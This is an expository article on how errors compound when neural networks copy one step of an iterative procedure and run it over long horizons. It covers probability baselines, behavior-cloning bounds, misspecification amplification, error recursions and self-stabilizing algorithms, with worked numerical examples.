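# Compounding error when neural networks imitate iterative algorithms

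## Copying one step and running it many times

Compounding error is the build-up of mistakes that can occur when a neural network learns to copy one step of a procedure and then runs repeatedly on its own output. It turns up wherever people train on short pieces of a process and use the result for long ones, such as when robots copy a human demonstrator, networks replace physics simulators, language models write an answer one fragment at a time, or AI agents work on a task for hours. If each step goes right 99 times in 100, most runs of a hundred steps may still fail. Whether they do depends on factors the 99 percent figure doesn't measure, above all how a mistake affects later steps.

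An iterative procedure consists of a state, an update rule and a stopping rule. The state is everything the procedure carries forward. The update rule turns the current state, plus any new input, into the next state, and the stopping rule determines when the run ends. When adding up a column of figures, for example, the state is the running total, which starts at 0. The update rule adds the next figure, and the run ends when no figures are left. For the column 12, −5, 30, the states are 0, 12, 7 and 37. One application of the update rule is a step, and the number of steps in a run is its horizon, H, which is 3 here.

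Suppose the second step yields 8 when it should yield 7. The third step correctly adds 30, but the total is 38 instead of 37. For this reason, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), which tests language models on running sums, uses two measures. Step accuracy counts an update as correct if it follows from the previous state, even if that state was already wrong. Task accuracy counts a run as correct only if it contains no mistakes.

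### Why one-step error is a poor guide

To make a learned copy of an update rule, researchers record the states that correct runs pass through and train a network, f, to turn each recorded state into the next. They then run f repeatedly from the starting state, using each output as the next input. This is called a rollout. During training, f always receives the correct previous state instead of its own output, a practice called teacher forcing. Language models mostly learn the same way. In training, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the true text so far, but in use, it has generated part of that text itself. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, complain that debates about these models routinely conflate training and use.

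The states in a rollout can therefore differ from those in the recording, a mismatch called covariate shift. For text, researchers usually call it exposure bias, which *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) treats as the same problem that imitation learning researchers had already analyzed. Training error is an average over recorded states, so it doesn't directly measure what f will do once a rollout leaves them. This may not matter much in a running sum, since a wrong total is still an ordinary number and the next addition is no harder. But a walking robot that tips a little too far may end up in postures that appear nowhere in the recording.

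Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, measured this gap by rebuilding a network that predicts the next state of a four-legged robot 50 times a second. One version was trained by teacher forcing and the other by predicting eight steps ahead on its own outputs. The teacher-forced version had 0.90 times the other's error at one step, but 1.5 times at 24 steps, 2.0 times at 100 steps, and 5.0 times at 368 steps. From step 29, it did worse than a forecast that nothing would change. Choosing between the two by one-step error would therefore have favored the version that was worse over long runs. The evidence is narrow because it comes from simulated recordings of one robot with one gait, and one of the three other network designs Singh tried showed no such reversal at 100 steps.

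*Conservative Discrete Structure Stabilizes Autoregressive Rollouts* (2026) describes another problem that average error can hide, this time in learned simulators of physical systems. A one-step prediction can have a small average error and still contain patches of negative density, which is physically impossible. Those patches distort the fields and flows from which later predictions start.

Small differences between networks can matter as much as differences in training method. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) trained networks to copy a simulated two-legged walker. They made the task as easy as they could, with plentiful data and no randomness in the walker's choices. The one-step loss fell smoothly, but the reward over 1,000-step rollouts swung wildly, even between consecutive training updates. Two networks with nearly the same weights and loss could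 therefore walk very differently.

Teacher forcing can also make a step look easier than it is. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point and the network has to write down the one that ends at a given goal. In training, the network receives the correct path so far, so every point after the first branch is a simple lookup. Only choosing the first branch requires looking ahead, and learning the lookups doesn't help the network learn to make that choice. Bachmann and Nagarajan tried two network designs, and both failed even on the kind of puzzle used in training.

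Rollout error can also grow when the copy is accurate. Wang, Cai and Hong (2026), in *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model*, fitted a model to a process that multiplies its state by 0.9 at each step and adds random noise. Their fitted coefficient was 0.9001, yet the squared error rose from 0.998 at one step to 5.10 at sixteen. The true coefficient gave the same figures, because the error came from accumulated noise that no copy could have predicted. A running sum has no such noise, so any error in it comes from the mechanism that does the adding.

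### What gets copied

Four kinds of procedure are relevant here, and they differ in what the state is and in who or what can determine the correct next step.

In imitation learning, the network copies an expert's decisions, such as a driver's steering, and the environment determines the rest of each update. The simplest method, behavior cloning, trains the network to predict the expert's next action in situations the expert visited. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) call it the dominant approach when only recorded data are available.

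A network can also copy a classical algorithm, such as one that sorts a list or finds the shortest route through a graph. Its training targets often include the algorithm's intermediate states, called hints. A computer can work out the correct next state from any valid state.

Learning algorithms are also iterative, because each step uses the results so far to produce a slightly better learner. A network trained on histories of such improvement may learn to improve during its own run, without any change to its weights.

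Finally, a language model can carry out a procedure given in its prompt, such as the running sum or instructions for booking a flight. The model may not have been trained on that procedure, and it keeps much of the state in the text it has written so far.

### The baseline

The usual starting point for all four is a piece of school probability. Let p be the probability that a step is correct, so that the per-step error rate is ε = 1 − p. Assume that p is the same at every step, that each step succeeds or fails independently of the others, and that nothing repairs an error. Two steps then both succeed with probability p × p, and a run of H steps succeeds with probability

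p^H.

To find the longest run that succeeds at a chosen rate s, set p^H = s and take logarithms. This gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), and so

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

Sinha and colleagues state the same result, rounded up to a whole step. At s = 0.5, one error per hundred steps allows a run of about 69 steps.

| Success per step, p | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 90% success | Horizon at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
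| 0.99 | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

For small ε, ln(p) is close to −ε, so the 50 percent horizon is roughly 0.693/ε. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten makes this horizon ten times longer. The right-hand column matters most when failure has serious consequences, because a run that has to succeed 99 times in 100 can be only about a sixty-ninth as long as one that may fail half the time. Radioactive decay follows the same arithmetic, so some analysts describe AI agents by a half-life.

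The pessimistic conclusion from this formula is that errors compound. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that at one error per hundred tokens, the chance of at least one error reaches 0.86 by 200 tokens. Sinha and colleagues draw the optimistic conclusion that once p is high, a small increase in it greatly lengthens the horizon. To double the 50 percent horizon from 64 steps to 128, p has to rise from 0.9892 to 0.9946, about half a percentage point. The next doubling takes about a quarter of a point, and the one after that an eighth. A test of single steps would therefore show smaller and smaller gains while the horizon kept doubling.

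The disagreement is partly about tone. A commenter quoted in the forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* says that halving the error rate "merely doubles" the length of a coherent sequence. Sinha and colleagues see the same doubling as a reason for further investment. The formula does not show how hard each halving is to achieve.

### LeCun's argument

The best-known pessimist is Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who was then also chief AI scientist at Meta. He criticized autoregressive language models, which produce one token at a time and feed each back in as input. In his lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2023) draws all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. If each token has probability e of leaving the smaller tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. This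 is the baseline with e in place of ε and n in place of H. LeCun concludes that such models "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

LeCun wrote that training can make e smaller but cannot eliminate the problem, in posts reproduced on a Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("autoregressive LLMs always err"). He still used the slide in *Objective-Driven AI*, a Harvard lecture (LeCun, 2024), and PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he repeated the verdict in September 2025.

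The algebra is undisputed, but Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions it depends on: errors are independent, their rate is constant, and none is repaired. Miranda thinks experiments have to test these assumptions. That seems right, because each can fail in ways that change the answer considerably.

LeCun himself calls the independence of errors "a very strong assumption" in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Suppose half of all runs involve problems the model handles perfectly and the other half involve problems on which it errs at 2 percent of steps, for an average error rate of 1 percent. Over 100 steps, 57 percent of runs succeed, compared with 37 percent if errors were independent at the same average rate, because clustering the errors in some runs leaves more runs without any.

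A constant error rate is just as doubtful. The chance of an error-free run depends on the hazard rate, the probability of failing at the next step given that the run has not yet failed. It is exactly the product of the chances of surviving each step, even if errors are not independent. If the hazard falls quickly enough, this product need not go to zero. With a hazard of 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, half of all runs never fail. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes a milder version for language, in which a few key tokens account for most of the risk and context determines the rest, so the number of tokens is the wrong measure of length. The hazard can also rise, as Sinha and colleagues found over the course of their running sums, which makes long runs worse than the baseline.

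A run may also recover from an error. Miranda suggests a process with two states, on track and off track, and some chance of getting back on track. If a run goes off track at 1 percent of steps and has a 10 percent chance of recovering at each step off track, the probability that it is on track settles at about 91 percent, whether at step 100 or step 10,000. One reply to the forum post goes further and says LeCun is simply wrong, because models reasoning in writing sometimes reach a wrong answer, revise it and end up right. This shows that errors can be repaired, but not that repair happens often enough to matter over thousands of steps. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) still adopts a condition under which later tokens cannot undo an earlier error.

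One long successful run cannot decide between these possibilities. At a constant error rate of 1 percent with no repair, a 2,000-token answer would be correct about twice in a billion tries, so a model that gets it right half the time does not have that error rate. It might still have a constant rate of 0.035 percent. Distinguishing the possibilities requires measuring success at many different lengths. On a plot of the logarithm of the success rate against H, the baseline is a straight line through the origin with slope ln(p). The curve flattens if the hazard falls and steepens if it rises.

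## How mistakes in copied decisions grow with the length of the run

The baseline counts a run as lost once it contains a mistake. In driving or walking, every step is scored, so the harm from a mistake depends on how many bad steps follow it. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that for behavior cloning the guaranteed limit on the total harm grows with the square of the number of steps in the run. Later work found that much of this growth disappears if the network can represent the expert and has enough demonstrations. If the network can't represent the expert, the length of the run matters again, for a different reason.

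### The quadratic bound

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Suppose the expert always picks the same action in a given state. On the states that the expert visits, the learner picks a different action at an average share ε of the steps. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is the average total cost of a run. The theorem, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it, is

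J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + εH².

Comparing a learner and an expert that start in the same state and get the same random draws shows where the square comes from. Until they first disagree, they pass through the same states, so the learner's error rate on the expert's states still applies. If every step is equally hard, the chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε, and the chance that it has come by step t is at most tε. This holds even if the errors aren't independent, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their chances.

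After the first mistake, the learner may be in a state that no demonstration covers, and ε no longer limits anything. In the worst case, it pays 1 for the mistake and 1 for each of the H − t steps that remain. Adding this up over all possible times of the first mistake gives

ε × (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = εH(H + 1)/2.

The total can reach εH² if the errors all fall on the first step, where they do the most damage. One factor of H comes from the number of steps where a mistake can happen, and the other from the number of steps it can affect.

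The table works this out for a learner that errs at one step in a thousand and never recovers.

| Horizon | Runs with a mistake | Average steps lost | Share of the run lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9 | 4.9% |
| 200 | 18.1% | 18.8 | 9.4% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 368 | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 9,001 | 90.0% |

Doubling the length of the run from 100 to 200 steps almost quadruples the loss. The growth slows in longer runs because the loss can't exceed the length of the run. If each mistake affected only the step on which it occurred, the loss at 100 steps would be 0.1 steps instead of 4.9.

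Janson (2024), in *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning*, a set of Harvard lecture slides, gives a three-state example in which the learner's loss grows quadratically with the number of steps, H. From the starting state, one action leads to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step, and the other leads to a bad state, which gives none. The expert goes to the good state and stays there, for a total reward of H − 1. The learner takes the wrong first action with probability Hε. It makes no mistakes in the good state, but in the bad state it always picks the wrong action and so never leaves. The error rate doesn't include these later mistakes because it is measured only in states the expert visits. Averaged over the H steps of the expert's run, it is exactly ε. The learner's average loss is Hε × (H − 1). With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, that is 9.9 of a possible 99.

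The number of mistakes can grow quadratically with the length of the run even when an error can be undone. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a predictor uses its own last output as input. Their formula matches a yes-or-no output that stays wrong after an error until a second error flips it back. At an error rate of 0.001, this gives an average of 4.7 wrong outputs in a run of 100 and 284 in a run of 1,000. In very long runs, about half of all outputs are wrong.

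### Is the square inevitable?

The theorem gives an upper bound on the damage from any policy with error rate ε, and the three-state example describes one such policy. Neither shows that training would produce that policy. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) points out that behavior cloning solves Ross and Bagnell's example perfectly after a single demonstration, because that demonstration contains the right action for every state the learner will reach.

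Rajaraman and colleagues therefore asked how well any learner can do with N demonstrations. They considered problems with a finite number of states, |S|, where the learner keeps a separate table of actions for each step of the run. Cloning copies the expert's action wherever a demonstration supplies one and has to guess elsewhere. At any given step, the average chance that the expert is in a state no demonstration reached at that step is at most of order |S|/N. Using this as ε in the older theorem gives an expected loss of at most order

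|S|H²/N.

To keep the total loss fixed while doubling the horizon, a learner would need four times as many demonstrations.

They then proved that no learner can beat this rate on every problem. In a state missing from the data, the learner has no record of what the expert would do or where its own actions would lead. Some problems contain enough such states, with bad enough consequences, to force the quadratic loss. This remains true even if the learner can run N times and query the expert in the states it reaches, as the interactive method DAgger does, though such queries may help a great deal on easier problems.

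Knowing how the environment responds to each action does help. Rajaraman and colleagues designed an algorithm that uses this knowledge and splits the demonstrations in two. It copies the expert exactly in states that appear in the first half. It chooses its other actions so that runs that leave those states end up where similar runs in the second half did. If the expert's actions aren't random, this reduces the loss to order |S|H^1.5/N. Their best lower bound for this setting is |S|H/N, so the loss still depends on the length of the run.

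These results settle how mistakes grow with run length for lookup tables with a separate entry for each step. But a neural network usually applies the same weights at every step, so an example from one part of a run can improve its decisions in another.

### Counting whole runs

Foster and colleagues, whose 2024 paper asked whether behavior cloning is all one needs, studied policies of any form, including neural networks. They trained with log loss and analyzed whole runs instead of single steps. For an expert whose actions aren't random, they obtained a bound of the form

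J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ C × R × log(|Π|/δ) / n.

Here J is average total reward, so the left side is the amount the learner falls short of the expert. The other symbols are:

- π\* is the expert's policy and π̂ is the learned one.
- R is the range of the total reward for a run, which lies between 0 and R.
- Π is the set of policies that the learner can choose from, and |Π| is their number. For networks with continuous weights, a count of meaningfully different policies takes its place.
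- n is the number of demonstrations, each a complete run.
- δ is the probability that the guarantee fails.
- C is a fixed constant.

The horizon doesn't appear. A simplified case explains why. Suppose every candidate policy is free of randomness and one of them is the expert's. Consider a bad candidate that departs from the expert somewhere in a share q of runs. It matches all n demonstrations with probability (1 − q)^n, which is at most e^(−qn). With |Π| candidates, the chance that any candidate this bad matches all the data is at most |Π| × e^(−qn). Setting this equal to δ and solving for q gives

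q = log(|Π|/δ) / n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that fits all the demonstrations departs from the expert in at most a fraction q of new runs. The loss on each of these runs is at most R. The argument does not use the number of steps in a run.

For instance, suppose 1,000 bits are enough to specify a policy, there are 100,000 demonstrations, and the permitted failure probability is 1 percent. Then q is about 0.7 percent, whether the runs have 100 steps or 10,000. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, the error rate per step would have to be about 7 in 10 million to produce so few bad runs over 10,000 steps. This is consistent with the baseline formula, because longer demonstrations contain more decisions by the same rule, and matching all of them requires a lower error rate per step.

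The older analysis would discard this information and use only the fact that the learner errs on at most 0.7 percent of the expert's steps. That average could come from a few runs that are wrong throughout or from many runs with one mistake each, and the εH² bound has to cover the second case. It therefore allows a loss of 70 at 100 steps and a total loss beyond 143 steps.

Log loss extends the whole-run argument to policies that choose actions at random. If the learner gives probability p to the action the expert took, its loss at that step is −log(p). The losses over a run add up to minus the logarithm of the product of these probabilities. That product is the probability that the learner would take all the expert's actions in the states of that run. The environment's probabilities are the same for every policy, so they don't affect which policy makes the run most likely. Training one step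 at a time with log loss therefore finds the policy under which the complete demonstrations are most likely.

Statisticians have long known how fast this kind of fitting converges. They usually measure it by squared Hellinger distance, which compares the probabilities p and q that two policies give to the same run and adds up (√p − √q)² over all possible runs. It is 0 if the policies behave identically and 2 if they never produce the same run. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the result of Foster and colleagues as a bound of 2 × log(|Π|/δ)/n on this squared distance. If the expert's choices are random, as the next word of a text is, and total reward lies between 0 and 1, the reward lost is at most the unsquared distance. The bound on lost reward then shrinks as 1/√n, which is slower than 1/n but still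 independent of H.

The bound can still depend on the length of the run through R or |Π|. R is 1 in a task that a run either completes or fails. If every step can earn 1, R equals H and the loss grows in proportion to the horizon, so the learner loses a constant share of the available reward. Under the quadratic bound, that share grows with H. log|Π| also grows with H if each step has its own parameters. Rajaraman and colleagues' lookup tables have both features. With |A| possible actions, R = H and log|Π| = H|S|log|A|, so the new bound gives H²|S|log|A|/n, which is the old quadratic rate apart from a logarithm. The two analyses are therefore consistent, and they differ in how much the learner reuses from step to step.

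Foster and colleagues tested the prediction in Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and in BeamRider, an Atari game, varying the number of demonstrations and the length of the runs (the horizon). The shortfall from the expert didn't depend on the horizon in Walker2d, and it fell slightly as the horizon grew in BeamRider. These are favorable cases because the experts were trained networks, which other networks can plausibly represent. Foster and colleagues also included a text-generation task in which a model has to write correctly nested brackets. In such a task, longer strings can require a more complex rule. If so, log|Π| grows with the horizon, and so does the bound, even with R fixed at 1.

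The guarantee holds only if the expert's policy is in Π, meaning the learner can represent it exactly, and the demonstrations are independent runs that correctly record what the expert did. There must also be enough demonstrations, because the bound is useless when their number, n, is smaller than log|Π|. Noisy experts need further analysis, as do continuous actions such as motor forces, because two policies can be very close without ever choosing the same number.

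Training also has to find the policy that best fits the data. A theorem about that policy doesn't cover the noise in training that made the rewards of Block and colleagues' copied walkers so erratic.

### When the learner cannot represent the expert

Often no policy in Π can match the expert exactly, however much data is used for training. Statisticians call this misspecification. For example, a human driver may remember a cyclist who is now out of sight, while the network receives only the current image. Similarly, a small language model trained to copy a large one may lack the capacity to do so.

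Rohatgi and colleagues asked how close training gets to that best available policy. They write D² for squared Hellinger distance over whole runs and look for guarantees of the form

D²(learned, expert) ≤ C_apx × D²(best in Π, expert) + sampling error.

The factor C_apx measures how much the error is amplified. If it stays constant as the run length H grows, longer runs don't amplify the error more. If the best available policy matches the expert exactly, the term that C_apx multiplies is zero, which is why amplification doesn't arise in the setting of Foster and colleagues. When no available policy matches the expert exactly (misspecification), Rohatgi and colleagues proved that log loss can have a factor proportional to H, even with unlimited data. The factor can be infinite if a policy in Π gives probability zero to something the expert does.

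*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) gives an example simple enough to check by hand. A model writes strings of H tokens, each a zero or a one. In the common context, each token should be a fair coin flip. In a rare context, which has probability 1/H, every token should be a one. The model has a single parameter θ between 0 and 1, shared by both contexts. At θ = 0, it flips fair coins in both contexts, which is correct only in the common one. Raising θ makes ones much more likely in the rare context and very slightly more likely in the common one.

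For H = 10,000, θ = 0 is almost obviously the best choice, since the model then goes wrong in only one context in 10,000 and its squared distance from the target is 0.0002. But log loss adds up over tokens. The rare context comes up once in H runs and then contributes H badly predicted tokens, so its total weight doesn't shrink as H grows. It pushes θ up with a force of at least 0.269, while the common context pushes θ down with a force of at most 0.25, so fitting ends at θ = 1.

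At θ = 1, the chance of a one in the common context rises from 50 percent to about 50.25 percent. This change is hard to see in any single token, but over 10,000 tokens it raises the expected number of ones from 5,000 to 5,025, with a standard deviation of 50. The squared distance for the whole run is now about 0.06, roughly 300 times that of the better model. The model hardly improves in the rare context, because 10,000 ones in a row are still practically impossible at 73 percent per token.

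In this example, the error grows with length even though no earlier token affects a later one. The contexts are the same in training and in use, so there is no covariate shift or exposure bias, and feeding the model its own outputs during training would change nothing. The error grows because the loss puts enormous weight on runs to which the model assigns almost no probability. Jiang and colleagues show that their method keeps amplification bounded if some available model assigns every run at least half the probability that the target assigns it.

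Rohatgi and colleagues analyze a statistical technique called the ρ-estimator, which compares pairs of candidate policies on entire runs and limits the influence of any one run. Its amplification factor is constant, so the demonstrations contain enough information to keep amplification from growing with the length of the run. But the technique has to search for a policy that does well against every other policy in Π, which is impractical for a large model.

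They also proved that changing the per-token loss isn't enough. Any method that builds the policy one step at a time, without sharing parameters between steps, has a factor of at least order H on some problem. In the problem they construct, however, the best policy's squared distance from the expert is 2^(−H), which is less than 10^(−30) at 100 steps and still negligible when multiplied by 100. The proof therefore doesn't show whether the factor matters at noticeable error levels. Learning the sequence in blocks of K tokens can lower the factor to order H/K for a simple class of models with two possible tokens, but the computation grows steeply with K.

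Jiang and colleagues determined the least amplification an efficient method can achieve under particular restrictions. The amplified quantity is the squared Hellinger distance between the target's distribution over whole sequences and that of the best model in the class. This differs from the per-step error rate ε, so the result is not a new version of εH². The models generate binary tokens, and the log-odds of each token are a weighted sum of known features, with both weights and features bounded in size. The learner must run in polynomial time and be proper, which means it returns a model from this class, with one set of weights for all positions and contexts.

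Under these conditions, one algorithm achieves a factor of order min{d, √H}, where d is the number of parameters. When d is large, it reduces the weight of training runs that would otherwise dominate the fit. Reducing their weight too far discards useful evidence, so the algorithm adds back a fraction τ of the ordinary, unfiltered fit. If α measures the part of the target's behavior that the best model can't explain, the two errors are of order α/τ and τHα. They balance at τ = 1/√H, where both are of order √H × α. In the coin-flip example there is only one parameter, so the factor is a constant and the algorithm avoids the bad fit.

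They also proved that no efficient proper learner can do better than order √H for models of every size. The proof assumes that no fast algorithm, even a randomized one, can solve every problem in NP. It encodes one of these hard problems in the task of choosing a single set of weights that works in all contexts. As with the coin flips, an error too small to notice in one token becomes detectable over a whole sequence.

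The table assumes that the best available model has a squared distance of one in a million and that the horizon is 10,000 steps. It leaves out constants and sampling error. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the loss of reward, as a share of the maximum, is at most of the order of the distance, so this bound grows with the square root of the factor that multiplies the squared distance.

| Method | Amplification factor | Squared distance | Limit on reward lost |
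|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss, worst case | H | 0.01 | 10% |
| Jiang and colleagues' algorithm, many parameters | √H | 0.0001 | 1% |
| ρ-estimator, impractical | constant | 0.000001 | 0.1% |

No one yet knows whether an efficient learner could beat √H by returning a model from outside the class. Jiang and colleagues note that their hard cases become easy for a generator that need not belong to the class, because it can read the answer from one bit of the context. Large neural networks also learn their own features, so neither the algorithm nor the lower bound applies to them directly. For language models, Rohatgi and colleagues add that the best available model may already be far from the distribution of all human text when the comparison covers entire documents. Multiplying a distance that is close to its maximum gives no useful limit, and they suggest looking for a different measure of misspecification.

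## When a small error dies out, persists or grows

When a neural network imitates a procedure whose state is a number, such as a position or a temperature, almost every step is slightly wrong, so the size of the error matters more than the number of wrong steps. How large the error becomes depends mostly on how the update changes the difference between two states. If the update shrinks differences, old errors fade while each step adds a new one. An error too small to notice at one step can still ruin a long run if the update makes differences grow.

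### The error recursion

Let F be the exact update and f the learned copy, and let both start from the same state. Write e(t) for the distance between the copy's state and the correct one after t steps. Two quantities limit how fast e(t) can grow:

- ε is the largest difference between the outputs of f and F when both receive the same state. Here it is a size, whereas in the baseline it was a probability.
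- L is the largest factor by which F stretches the distance between two states. Two states that lie a distance d apart are at most L × d apart after one update.

Before each step, the copy's state is off by e(t). Even the exact update could turn that into an error of L × e(t), and the copy adds at most ε of its own. Therefore

e(t+1) ≤ L × e(t) + ε.

Starting from no error, the limit is ε after one step, ε(1 + L) after two and ε(1 + L + L²) after three. Adding up H such terms gives

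e(H) ≤ ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1),

or simply εH when L = 1. For ε = 0.01, the limits are as follows.

| Stretch factor, L | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.096 | 0.63 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1.01 | 0.105 | 1.7 | about 21,000 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | about 1,378 | about 2.5 × 10^40 |

After ten steps the rows still look alike, so a short test would hardly distinguish them. If L is below 1, the error never exceeds ε/(1 − L), however long the run. If L is 1, as in the running sum, errors persist and add up unless something, such as rounding to whole numbers, removes them.

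If L is above 1, a better copy helps little. At L = 1.1, making errors ten times smaller allows only about 24 more steps, because an error grows almost tenfold in 24 steps (1.1^24 ≈ 9.85). In the baseline, making errors ten times rarer made the horizon ten times longer.

These are worst cases. Errors with random signs partly cancel, so at L = 1 the typical error after 100 steps would be nearer 0.1 than 1. An update may also stretch differences in some states and shrink them in others. An early error is then scaled by the product of the factors along the run, so a factor of 1.1 followed by one of 0.8 reduces it to 0.88 of its original size.

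The derivation requires ε to hold in the states the copy actually reaches, which may not appear in the recording. The same algebra works if we measure ε in the correct states and take L from the copy f instead of F. We can then get ε from the recorded data but may learn little about L, because a copy can agree closely with F in every recorded state and still respond quite differently to a small push away from those states.

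### Solving equations with inexact steps

Numerical analysts use this recursion to study iterative solvers whose steps are only approximately right. To solve 2w = 6, for example, one can start at w = 0 and repeat

w ← w + 0.25 × (6 − 2w).

Starting from 0, repeatedly halving the number and adding 1.5 produces 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625, and approaches 3. Each step halves the distance to the answer, so the contraction factor L is 0.5. If every step is off by up to 0.01, the iteration still ends within 0.02 of the answer.

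*Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this analysis to a transformer, the network design behind most language models. The network receives N input-output examples and must predict the output for a new input. Kernel ridge regression, a standard method for this, finds a weight for each example by solving N linear equations.

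Yan and colleagues chose the network's parameters by hand so that each pair of layers performs one correction like the one above. The attention parts combine information across examples. The other parts approximate functions such as 1/x and x² with short straight lines, so every correction has a small error.

In their version of the recursion, a matrix A takes the place of L. Its norm, ‖A‖, is the most by which it can stretch an error. If the corrections are small enough, ‖A‖ is below 1, and the error after ℓ steps is at most

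‖A‖^ℓ × e(0) + B/(1 − ‖A‖),

where B is the largest error that one step adds. More layers shrink the first term, and wider layers shrink the second. For a prediction ten times as accurate, their construction needs a fixed number of extra layers and about three times the width.

The closer ‖A‖ is to 1, the more layers the guarantee requires. If the strength of regularization (the penalty that keeps the solution smooth) stays fixed as the prompt gets longer, ‖A‖ moves toward 1 and the required number of layers grows slightly faster than N. In tests on 12-layer transformers trained in the ordinary way, Yan and colleagues also found that longer prompts needed more layers to come close to the exact solution. This doesn't establish that these networks run this particular solver, because their late layers resembled the late steps of five different solvers about equally, as one would expect when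 all five approach the same answer.

### Errors that an algorithm repairs

A single stretch factor can hide large differences between errors. The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds shortest paths from a starting point s by keeping an estimated distance to every other point and lowering it whenever a shorter route turns up. Lowering an estimate in this way is called relaxation. Take three one-way roads: s to a has length 1, a to b has length 1, and s to b has length 5. The correct distances are 1 to a and 2 to b. With d for the estimates, the update for b is

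d(b) ← min{d(b), d(s) + 5, d(a) + 1}.

Suppose a mistake sets d(b) to 4. The next relaxation takes the smallest of 4, 5 and 2, which restores the correct estimate of 2. If the mistake sets d(b) to 1 instead, the minimum is 1 in that round and every later one. The algorithm therefore corrects overestimates but keeps underestimates. L is 1 for this update because taking a minimum never increases the difference between two estimates, but L doesn't show whether an error will be corrected or persist.

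In a learned copy, this asymmetry turns noise into a downward drift. Suppose the copy adds a random error to d(b) in every round, equally often up and down, with a standard deviation of 0.01, while the distance to a stays correct. The next round removes the upward errors but keeps the downward ones. On average, the estimate will be about 0.07 too low after 100 rounds and 0.8 after 10,000.

The algorithm can avoid this problem by calculating d(b) afresh in each round as min{d(s) + 5, d(a) + 1}, without using its old value. Wrong values of 4 and 1 then both become 2 at the next step. Correction can take longer on a map with loops. If roads join two points in both directions, both distances can be too low because each is calculated from the other. Every trip around the loop adds its length, so the false distances rise until a true route is shorter.

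Edsger Dijkstra described the general property of self-stabilization in *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control* (1974). A self-stabilizing system reaches a legitimate state from any starting state in a finite number of steps and then remains in legitimate states. It therefore recovers from any corruption of its state without having to detect the corruption.

One of Dijkstra's examples is a ring of machines in which exactly one at a time should have permission to act. With three machines, each stores a 0, 1 or 2. Machine 0 has permission when its number equals machine 2's, and it then adds 1 to its number, going from 2 back to 0. Each other machine has permission when its number differs from the previous machine's, which it then copies. From 0, 0, 0 the ring moves to 1, 0, 0, then 1, 1, 0, then 1, 1, 1, as permission passes from one machine to the next.

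Suppose an error leaves the ring at 1, 0, 2, where machines 1 and 2 both have permission. A move by either machine repairs the ring. If machine 1 acts, the numbers become 1, 1, 2 and only machine 2 has permission. If machine 2 acts, they become 1, 0, 0 and only machine 1 has permission.

Such a guarantee requires the steps after the disturbance to be correct, so a learned copy that errs often may never go long enough without a new mistake to finish the repair. It also requires the information needed to rebuild the state to remain available. In the shortest-path example, the road lengths are still on the map. A running sum can't stabilize like this, because the figures already added are gone.

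### When the copy is less stable than the expert

When a robot's actions are real numbers, such as steering angles, a copy almost never matches the expert exactly, so Foster and colleagues' whole-run bounds for deterministic experts no longer help. One might still expect small copying errors to fade if the machine is stable, meaning that it damps disturbances both on its own and under the expert's control.

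Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that this hope can fail badly. Their central example has a state of two numbers, x and y, and two actions, u and v. The learner doesn't know which of two systems it is in. With the example's one free parameter set to ½, the next values x′ and y′ are

System 1: x′ = 1.5x + 0.75y + u and y′ = −0.75x + v

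System 2: x′ = −0.875x + 0.75y + u and y′ = v

Both systems settle to zero without any action, and each has an expert that brings it to zero in one step. In system 1 the expert sets u = −1.5x − 0.75y and v = 0.75x, and in system 2 it sets u = 0.875x − 0.75y and v = 0.

Suppose that x is 0 in all the demonstrations. Both experts then choose u = −0.75y and v = 0, so their recordings are identical. A learner that matches these recordings and responds smoothly to the state will use something close to u = ax − 0.75y for small errors, but the data don't determine a. Each step then multiplies an error in x by 1.5 + a in system 1 and by −0.875 + a in system 2.

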